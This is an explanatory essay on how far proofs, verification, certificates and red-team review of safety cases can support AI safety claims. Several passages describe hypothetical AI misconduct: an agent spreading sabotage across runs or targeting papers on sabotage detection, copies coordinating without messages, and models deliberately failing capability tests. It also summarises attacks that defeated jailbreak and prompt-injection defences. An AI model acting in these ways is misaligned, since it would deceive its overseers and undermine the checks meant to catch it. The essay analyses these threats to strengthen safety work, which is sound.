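The two claims that rest on the prover-estimator theorem are now better supported than when Buhl and colleagues wrote, although the theorem had to be corrected first. Both claims also depend on others that are unproven. A theorem that good debaters exist is of little use if training cannot find them or if the debaters deliberately underperform. Debate also gives useful answers only where arguments are stable, and stability is one of the two points for which Buhl and colleagues gave no evidence.

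Examining every argument may not lead to the truth, because a debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims. For example, it could argue in one subclaim that a training run "converged" because the error stopped falling, and in another use "converged" to mean that the model had reached its best possible performance. A judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination was meant to prevent this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. Buhl and colleagues also worry that some truths about AI research depend on experience and taste, and that no step-by-step argument can establish them.

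There is now better evidence about human judges, but it does not favour the sketch. Buhl and colleagues are concerned about systematic errors because they expect random ones to cancel out over training. Accuracy figures alone do not distinguish the two. Judges who are right 58% to 65% of the time may still provide a useful training signal if their mistakes are random, but if they consistently favour a certain kind of false argument, training will teach the debaters to use it.

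For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, on average at most one action in 1,000 is bad, and sabotaging a research paper takes ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more bad actions in one run is at most about one in nine million. But an agent that took ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others would have the same average error rate and would sabotage a tenth of its papers.

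The datacentre resets are meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without exchanging messages. The copies would not need to coordinate if each one sabotaged only papers on a particular subject, such as methods for detecting sabotage.

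## The record where the same systems were both proved and attacked

Nobody has yet seriously attacked a debate system that meets the conditions of the repaired theorem, so there is little evidence about how much protection the theorem's guarantee gives in practice. The record is longer in other fields, where programmers, machine-learning researchers and cryptographers have published guarantees about systems that other people then tried hard to break.

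### A verified compiler under random testing

A compiler translates the code a programmer writes into instructions for a processor, so a faulty compiler can break a correct program. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes in verifying large software. The proof is eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

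In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside other C compilers, including the widely used GCC and LLVM. Their tool, Csmith, writes random but valid C programs, each of which ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one version printed a different number from the others, its compiler probably had a bug, so the researchers didn't need to know the right number in advance.

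Over three years, this method exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced a wrong translation.

CompCert's wrong translations came from outside the proof, however. Some arose in the front end, the part that reads the program, which the proof did not cover at the time. Others came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to set aside 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction stores this number in a 16-bit field, which has room for 32,768 at most. The model left out this limit, so the proof was about a slightly different processor from the real one. (The next tool in the chain noticed the problem and rejected the instruction.)

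The verified part did much better. Csmith found many bugs in the other compilers' optimisers, which rewrite programs to make them run faster. CompCert's optimiser is verified, and about six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong translations in the version under development in early 2011.

A search that finds nothing is usually weak evidence, but this one is stronger because it found wrong translations in every other compiler tested, which shows it could find them. Planted flaws serve a similar purpose in auditing games, but flaws that arose naturally make a better comparison.

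### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, which the researchers found by reading and testing the code. Such systems keep data consistent across several computers even if some crash or lose contact. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

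Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system. For example, one system could return inconsistent data if the network delivered the same packet twice, because the proof assumed this would not happen. Three other bugs were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols themselves.

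People who know which parts are verified may spend more time on the others, so the study probably overstates how cleanly the bugs divide between verified and unverified code. But Csmith generated its tests without any information about which parts of CompCert were verified, and the bugs it found divide the same way. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that concentrates its tests on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. In both studies, testing was still necessary, but the proofs greatly reduced the amount of code worth testing.

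### Turning tests into theorems

Experts spent years on CompCert, while the AI model Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries within a few weeks. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published these proofs in October 2026, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they contain about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a typical program of 18,000 processor instructions.

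The project started from fuzz tests, which feed random inputs to a library to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously runs such tests on open-source software. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB. These inputs can be more than 500 million bits long, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 of them, and fuzzing could only ever try a negligible fraction.

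In a comparison on seven planted bugs, random testing missed five and proof missed none. Proof was bound to miss none, because if some input crashes a program, the claim that no input crashes it is false, and a sound proof checker will not accept a proof of it. The five misses are more informative, because they show how much a standard testing method can overlook. Claude also found hundreds of real bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overwrite memory.

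The guarantee is narrow, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that it covers only the specified entry points and does not rule out other bugs in the libraries. The proofs are also about programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few phones or laptops use. And the theorem rules out crashes but not wrong output, so a decompression library that turned every file into an empty one would satisfy it.

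Claude proved more demanding properties in a few cases. It showed that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard version, behaves.

A proof checker cannot verify that the description is accurate, so the team tested it. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. The 850 or so disagreements were known edge cases. The tests complement the proof well, since the proof only shows that the program matches the description.

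### Signal's code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied machine-written proofs to Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Researchers had already verified parts of its design. In *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023) used two verification tools on PQXDH, the procedure Signal uses to start a conversation securely even if an attacker later has a quantum computer. They found some issues and worked with Signal's developers to improve the procedure. But programmers can still implement a sound design incorrectly.

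*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how a system called AlphaProof Code extended the proofs down to individual machine instructions. The proved properties include forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become private again after a theft).

The work took four weeks. As a check, the team put two historical bugs back into test programs, and the system proved that each broke a security theorem. The agents also flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

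The project verified a small program that uses Signal's library to start a one-to-one conversation and exchange messages, not the whole library. The table compares this work with the no-crash proofs.

| | No-crash proofs | Signal proofs |
|---|---|---|
| What the proofs establish | Normal exit on every input under 64 MB | Secrecy and authenticity of one-to-one messages |
| Length | About 180 million lines of Rocq | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |
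| Trusted base | Models of RISC-V and Linux, the 239 statements, Rocq's core | About 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor model, Lean's core, assumptions about the cryptography |
| Outside the proofs | Multiple threads, code loaded while the program runs, faulty hardware, wrong answers | Key generation and the rest of the library |

Both projects verified compiled programs, which removes the compiler from the trusted base, an important gain given how many compiler bugs Csmith found. But as Keles points out, the remaining trusted base is still large and needs its own checking. Reading the 26,000 trusted lines for Signal, about 500 book pages, is far better than reading 6.5 million lines, but a reviewer could still miss a mistake that undermines every proof.

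The Ethereum Foundation publishes this kind of information in a form that other projects could copy. For proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, it lists everything a reader must trust, including the tools that translate SP1's rules and the processor specification into Lean. It also says the proofs cover only some of SP1's rules.

### When AI also writes the specification

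An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof may prove the wrong thing. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this common problem by starting from existing tests. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples of the problem. In one, an AI model had to translate a deliberately wrong step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

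Such mistakes are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another, models wrote specifications of real distributed systems. Nearly all were valid in form, but they scored only around 46% for matching the code. One model essentially copied its specification from the appendix of a well-known paper, and the result had little to do with the program.

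When few people could write large proofs, readers relied on peer review and the authors' reputations to rule out trivial theorems. Keles thinks this will no longer work, because AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by roughly a thousand. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using a fixed program instead of a language model to translate code into its formal model, then checking whether both versions agree on the same random inputs. They work for a company that sells verification, but their advice matches what Anthropic and Theorem did with the Python interpreter.

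### Failed proofs as a way to find bugs

A logic bug makes a library give wrong answers without crashing, so automated tools rarely detect it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and reports that the simplest worked best. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, one of the two best methods was to have the model read the code and look for flaws. The other was to ask it for an informal proof that the code is correct, and to investigate wherever the proof failed.

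Anthropic used this method on the programming language Rust, whose compiler is supposed to reject any ordinary program that could misuse memory. Claude tried to prove that it does and found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after the computer has released it for other uses. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years.

Anthropic also found over 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which examines small programs and decides whether they are safe to run inside the operating system. The verifier is a working example of the kind of gate that guaranteed safe AI requires, except that it analyses each program itself instead of checking a proof that comes with it. This analysis requires much more complicated code, which leaves more room for mistakes.

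### Defences for neural networks

Researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Many have published defences. They usually tested a defence against existing attacks, found that most failed, and reported success. Other researchers then designed adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence.

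In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and defeated six completely and one partly. By 2020, many authors were trying adaptive attacks on their own defences before publication. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected 13 such defences and got past all of them.

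*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same for language models. It covers 12 defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in a document. The researchers got past all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Altogether, 32 of 34 defences failed fully or partly. The researchers did not choose the defences at random, so this is not an estimate of the general failure rate. It does show that authors judge their own work poorly, even when they know about adaptive attacks and try to use them. An author who has spent a year on a defence has usually fixed every weakness they can think of, so their own final tests are likely to find nothing.

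Some defences without proofs have withstood attacks. The best known of these from 2018 trains a network on altered pictures so that it learns to classify them correctly. Later attacks have lowered the network's measured accuracy only slightly. But nobody can rule out a better attack, and the network is much less accurate on ordinary pictures than one trained in the usual way.

### Certificates

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a certain kind can succeed on a given input. For an image classifier, it might guarantee that every picture within a set distance of the original receives the same label.

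Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), is a way to obtain certificates for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original can only slightly alter the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability at least *p*, the answer stays the same for every change of size less than

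*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1, so the certificate covers changes of size up to 0.5.

If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.997. With σ = 0.25, this certifies a radius of about 0.69. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would require *p* to be at least about 0.99999998, which would take roughly 150 million copies to establish.

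More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p* but makes pictures harder to recognise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using one network to clean up the noisy pictures and another to classify them. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the classifier was right about 89% of the time alone and about 83% with smoothing. For 71% of pictures, the smoothed classifier's answer was both right and certified against changes of size up to 0.5.

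A change this small could shift a single colour value in one pixel by half its range, or all 150,528 values in a typical picture by a third of one brightness level out of 255. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left usually changes the picture by far more, so the certificate does not cover it.

The two networks in that experiment have about 860 million parameters between them. Smoothing can handle networks of this size because it only has to run them. Methods that analyse a network's weights are harder to scale because they must track every value each unit could take. In a 2022 competition for such tools, the largest network had about 138 million parameters, and the tools had to consider only very small changes to the input. The guarantees from these tools do not rely on random sampling, whereas a smoothing certificate does and so has a small chance of being wrong.

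Adaptive attacks cannot defeat a valid certificate when its assumptions hold, but those assumptions can be wrong for the software that actually runs. Computers store most numbers only approximately. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, and the same kind of mistake caused a bug in binary search. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found pictures that a network misclassified even though a tool had certified that no such pictures existed. They also built networks that a tool would wrongly certify.

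### How cryptographers prove security

Cryptographers usually prove a scheme secure through a reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem that people believe is too hard to solve.

Michael Rabin published a good example in 1979. The public key in his system is a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Breaking the system means finding square roots modulo *N*, where only the remainder after dividing by *N* counts. Anyone with a machine that does this can use it to find the secret primes.

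Take *N* = 77. The user of the machine picks a number, say 10, and squares it to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. They give the machine 23 and ask for a square root. There are four possible answers: 10, 32, 45 and 67. All four give the same remainder, so the machine's answer can't depend on which one the user picked, and half the time it will be 32 or 45. If it returns 45, the user subtracts 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes. If the machine returns 10 or 67, the user tries again with another number.

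Anyone who can break the system can therefore factor *N*. If factoring is infeasible when *N* has hundreds of digits, so is breaking the system.

The same calculation also works as an attack. If the owner of the key takes square roots on request, an attacker can use the owner in place of the machine and learn the secret primes. The theorem covers only attackers who see the public key and the encrypted messages, not those who can also request square roots, so whether the system is secure depends on the threat model.

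### When an assumption falls

If somebody found a fast way to factor large numbers, the reduction would still be valid, but it would no longer be a reason to trust the system. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly. Cryptographers have since developed replacements based on lattices. Many of these use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry keeps the keys short.

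On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This is much faster than exponential time. For a problem of size *n* = 1,024, 2ⁿ has 309 digits, while *n* to the power log₂ *n*, a typical quasi-polynomial, has 31. (These figures illustrate the difference and are not the running time of Anthropic's algorithm.)

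In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards based on structured lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep switching to these standards. Three other papers that Anthropic published the same day support the security of some kinds of lattice system.

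The result matters for the Signal proofs, which DeepMind had announced less than three weeks earlier. Signal's protection against quantum computers relies on ML-KEM, and the proofs assume that such components are secure. If a later version of the attack broke ML-KEM, the proofs would still pass the checker, but Signal's messages would no longer be safe from someone with a quantum computer.

Computer scientists use the same kind of argument to show that a problem has no fast algorithm. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. For about 30 years, researchers assumed that this takes roughly *n*² steps. From this they concluded that many other problems must take as long, such as deciding whether any three of *n* points lie on a straight line.

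That reduction replaces each number *a* with the point (*a*, *a*³). Three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a line. For example, −3, 1 and 2 add up to zero, and their points (−3, −27), (1, 1) and (2, 8) lie on a line of slope 7. A fast method for finding three points on a line would therefore give a fast method for 3SUM.

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP…*, which refutes the assumption. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. The paper lowers the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992. It also refutes a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network, lowering that exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

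The reduction from 3SUM to points on a line is still correct. It no longer shows that finding such points takes *n*² steps, but it does not provide a faster method either. The practical effect is also small, since the new exponent saves about 2% on a list of a trillion numbers if constant factors are ignored. A slightly weaker assumption, for example that nobody can get the exponent below 1.99, would still imply almost everything researchers cared about.

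How the assumption failed matters more for safety proposals. The evidence for it was that many capable people had looked for a faster method and not found one. That result depended on their abilities as well as on the difficulty of the problem, and a new kind of searcher succeeded. More such cases may follow. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a US government warning on 2 December that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on today. These weaknesses are separate from the lattice results, and the companies have not published the details.

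### Can AI safety follow cryptography's path?

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a non-profit that hopes to do for AI safety what theorists did for cryptography. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, two of the cryptographers who proved that backdoors can be undetectable, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute.

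RESI argues that early encryption went through a long cycle of breaking and patching, which ended when researchers wrote precise definitions of security and invented methods that met them under explicit assumptions. Some of those methods have withstood decades of attack and enormous growth in computing power. In this view, AI safety is still in the earlier phase. Testing and red-teaming are crucial for finding failures, but they cannot show that important kinds of failure are absent. RESI therefore recommends that developers specify safety properties in advance and build systems whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment.

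The history of neural-network defences fits this description of early encryption well, because each defence looked sound until somebody else attacked it. The two fields also differ in important ways.

In 1982, Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of secure encryption that researchers can express as a game. An attacker chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one of them. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess correctly which one it is noticeably more than half the time. The definition doesn't depend on what the messages mean. Nobody has found a similar way to define harm, which depends on an output's meaning and its effects on the world.

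The comparison works better for safety properties that don't depend on meaning, such as limits on how much information a system can send out, or evidence that the model on a server is the one the auditors examined. RESI's likely first topics include verification, modular designs and cryptographic tools for AI safety, which suggests it will start with problems of this kind.

Encryption gives the defender a built-in advantage, because users hold a secret that the attacker lacks. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try. Adding 100 bits multiplies that number by about 10³⁰, and the user barely notices the difference. Cryptographers can therefore leave a large margin for attackers who are better than expected.

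The people overseeing a superhuman system usually have no such advantage. The closest equivalent is the honest debater's computational advantage in doubly-efficient debate, but it is useless if the judge checks the disputed step incorrectly. Nobody knows of a change as small as adding one bit that would make human judgement twice as reliable.

Anyone can attack the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. The problem is the same everywhere, so it hardly matters who attempts it, and anyone can confirm a success by multiplying the factors. People have strong incentives to try because a success would make them famous. They have tried for decades without finding a fast method, which is some evidence that the assumption is true.

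Safety proposals rely on different kinds of assumption, such as "human judges make few systematic errors", which concerns particular people, questions and AI systems. Evidence for such an assumption does not accumulate in the same way, because a test on this year's model may not apply to next year's. A refutation is also hard to confirm if nobody knows the right answers. The AI system itself may be the first to discover that the assumption is false, and it might have reasons not to reveal it.

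When a cryptographic assumption weakens, engineers can replace the affected scheme and apply what they learned to the next one. Replacement can take years, and anyone who recorded old messages may be able to read them later, but the rest of the world carries on. If a safety assumption about a superhuman system fails, people might not get a chance to recover. Cryptography's record is therefore less reassuring for AI safety than it looks, because its reliability today owes a lot to earlier failures that people survived.

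RESI says that definitions, impossibility results and partial guarantees can be useful steps even though it does not promise one breakthrough that solves the whole problem, and that AI tools should speed up the work. This is reasonable because, even if most of cryptography's methods do not carry over, the habit of writing down definitions and assumptions does, and it lets outsiders attack a proposal more efficiently. The verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined were easier to test for this reason.

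RESI also plans to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine safe parts into larger systems. Cryptographers know from experience that such guarantees may fail. A one-time pad hides a message perfectly by adding a random key to it, letter by letter. If someone uses the same key for a second message, an attacker can subtract one encrypted message from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two original messages, which is often enough to work out both, even though each encryption was perfectly secure alone. Similarly, an AI agent might combine a model trained through debate, a verified container and a certified monitor, and a separate proof for each part would not show that the combination is safe.

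## Red-team review: attacking the argument itself

The claim that a debate-trained model, a verified container and a certified monitor are safe together needs its own argument. People usually write such arguments in ordinary language, which proof checkers can't assess, so red-team reviewers have to check them.

Red-team reviewers ask whether the specified property is the one that matters, whether the assumptions are believable, and whether the tests are relevant to the claim. For instance, they could object that users also need correct answers, which the no-crash proofs don't guarantee.

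### Builder and breaker

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (2021), describes a simple way to organise a review. A builder proposes a training strategy and explains why it should produce a safe system. A breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy produces an unsafe one. The description must be specific and consistent with what people know about machine learning, but the world need not be likely. The builder then changes the strategy or explains why that world is impossible, and the breaker tries again. One person can play both roles, and nobody has to train a model.

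Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the forecast picture will look normal. The predictor may still represent the theft internally, because that helps it forecast what happens next. The researchers want to train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions truthfully. One round might go like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

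1. The builder suggests collecting 10,000 scenarios so simple that people know what happened, and training the reporter to give the same answers as people do.
2. The breaker describes a reporter that has learned to work out what a person watching the camera would believe. People are right in all 10,000 scenarios, so this reporter gives the same answers as an honest one, and training cannot tell them apart. When the thief uses the photograph, it answers that the diamond is safe.
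3. The builder adds harder scenarios, which experts label with the help of extra cameras.
4. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to predict the experts' conclusions instead. If the experts get 1% of the labels wrong, an honest reporter scores 99% and the imitator scores 100%, so training favours the imitator.

The strategy has failed by the method's standard because nobody has ruled out the breaker's world. This does not show that real training would produce an imitator. An experiment might well find an honest reporter in a small model, but the builder would still have no reason to expect one in a much more capable model. The standard is also strict enough that a breaker can reject a strategy that would have worked in practice. If the breaker runs out of ideas, the strategy has been tested only against the worlds that one person could imagine.

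### Claims, evidence and defeaters

When a developer has a real system and test results, reviewers usually work from a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common structure. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot break into our servers". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

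A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or to doubt that it follows from the evidence. Suppose a model failed an hour-long hacking test. A reviewer might point out that the model will have weeks in real use. The test result is still correct, but it no longer gives much support to the claim that the model can't hack.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what a red team can attack in a long safety case. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this with four subclaims, including one about experience with earlier models and one about its alignment tests, but each subclaim describes such misalignment only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

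Four weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each piece of evidence halves the odds. Four independent pieces reduce them to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. But if all four depend on models not recognising tests, together they may be worth little more than one, which leaves odds of about 1 to 8, or 11%. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Reviewers therefore have to look for dependence between pieces of evidence as well as for faults in each.

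Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and often have no agreed right answers to test against. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, that model may also change without notice.

### An outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, describes an attempt to find weaknesses in that safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked from public documents, though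 DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review.

The reviewers first read the case separately and listed their concerns. They then clarified its scope, described the system and where it would run, and brainstormed ways it could cause harm. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and criticised each other's work. The team also weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment.

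DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: situational awareness (knowing enough about itself and its circumstances to act on them) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It argues that Gemini lacks at least one of these and so cannot cause severe harm. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Evidence that Gemini lacks either ability would be enough, so the argument can survive a successful attack on the tests for one of them. But if a model can cause severe harm without great stealth, the stealth tests become irrelevant and the argument depends entirely on showing that Gemini lacks situational awareness.

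The reviewers challenged the claim about stealth with two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software update sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both companies had access to a critical system, and the damage required no stealth because the ordinary controls failed.

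These examples are good but not decisive. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's losses fall below this threshold. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, a standard that neither accident clearly meets. Still, both accidents show that a single bad change can get past ordinary oversight, and DeepMind offered little evidence to the contrary. It labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees.

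The reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model with it fails one time in 20. After a failure, the chance that the model lacks the ability is 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%. Now suppose that half of all models with the ability would always fail on purpose, while the rest still fail one time in 20. The chance after a failure is then only 1/(1 + 0.525), or about 66%. Further failures cannot raise it above 67%, because they don't rule out a model that is failing on purpose.

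That example is this report's own. The reviewers did not publish numbers because the inputs would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged the tests to be moderate support for the claim that Gemini does badly on tasks like the ones DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could.

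They also could not tell what "internal deployment" covered. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search, so the possible harm depends heavily on the answer. It was also unclear how long the case would remain valid. It relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but situational awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind will probably try to increase it.

The review appeared ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, too late to affect the release. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case when deciding to release the model. They praised the case for being unusually explicit and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field. Being explicit also made the case easier to attack, just as a written list of assumptions makes a proof easier to attack.

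**Estimating what reviewers missed.** The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who believe in their own work. This is sensible, but a determined critic can find gaps in almost any argument, so a long list of defeaters does not by itself distinguish a bad case from a good one. A short list does not show that a case is sound either.

When two reviewers read the argument separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws on the first reviewer's list, and so probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if the flaws one reviewer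 misses are also hard for the other to find.

### Borrowing somebody else's safety case

Many companies will want to use a powerful model without being able to examine it themselves. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explores whether such a company could reuse DeepMind's case. Its example is RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write software for its products but worries that the agent might scheme.

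When the team built RobotCorp's case, it withdrew the part of DeepMind's reasoning that rests on human oversight, because a different company has different staff, tools and procedures. The team also raised timing problems with a claim that RobotCorp could shut the agent down if something went wrong. There may be a delay between noticing a problem and responding, and the agent may become more capable while the case is still in force. Shutting the agent down also doesn't affect code that is already in robots on factory floors.

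This exercise used a fictional company, so it cannot show how well a real one would manage, but it does suggest that a safety case cannot simply be passed on with the model. Barrett and colleagues think customers would benefit from model-only safety cases that they could build into their own, but report that the leading developers do not provide them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has produced the longest series of outside reviews of one developer's arguments. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had given METR both redacted and unredacted versions of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that Anthropic had presented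 the evidence about a later model, Opus 4.6, clearly for the most part, but could have analysed it further in places.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its argument covered only full automation, although AI could make research much faster, and more dangerous, well before that.

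METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and several months of public experience had since supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed all these faults, and the same reasoning could lead to a wrong conclusion about the next model. METR expected Anthropic to correct its public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

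**The November finding.** The speed of research became the main issue later in the year. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

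The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close the call was and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

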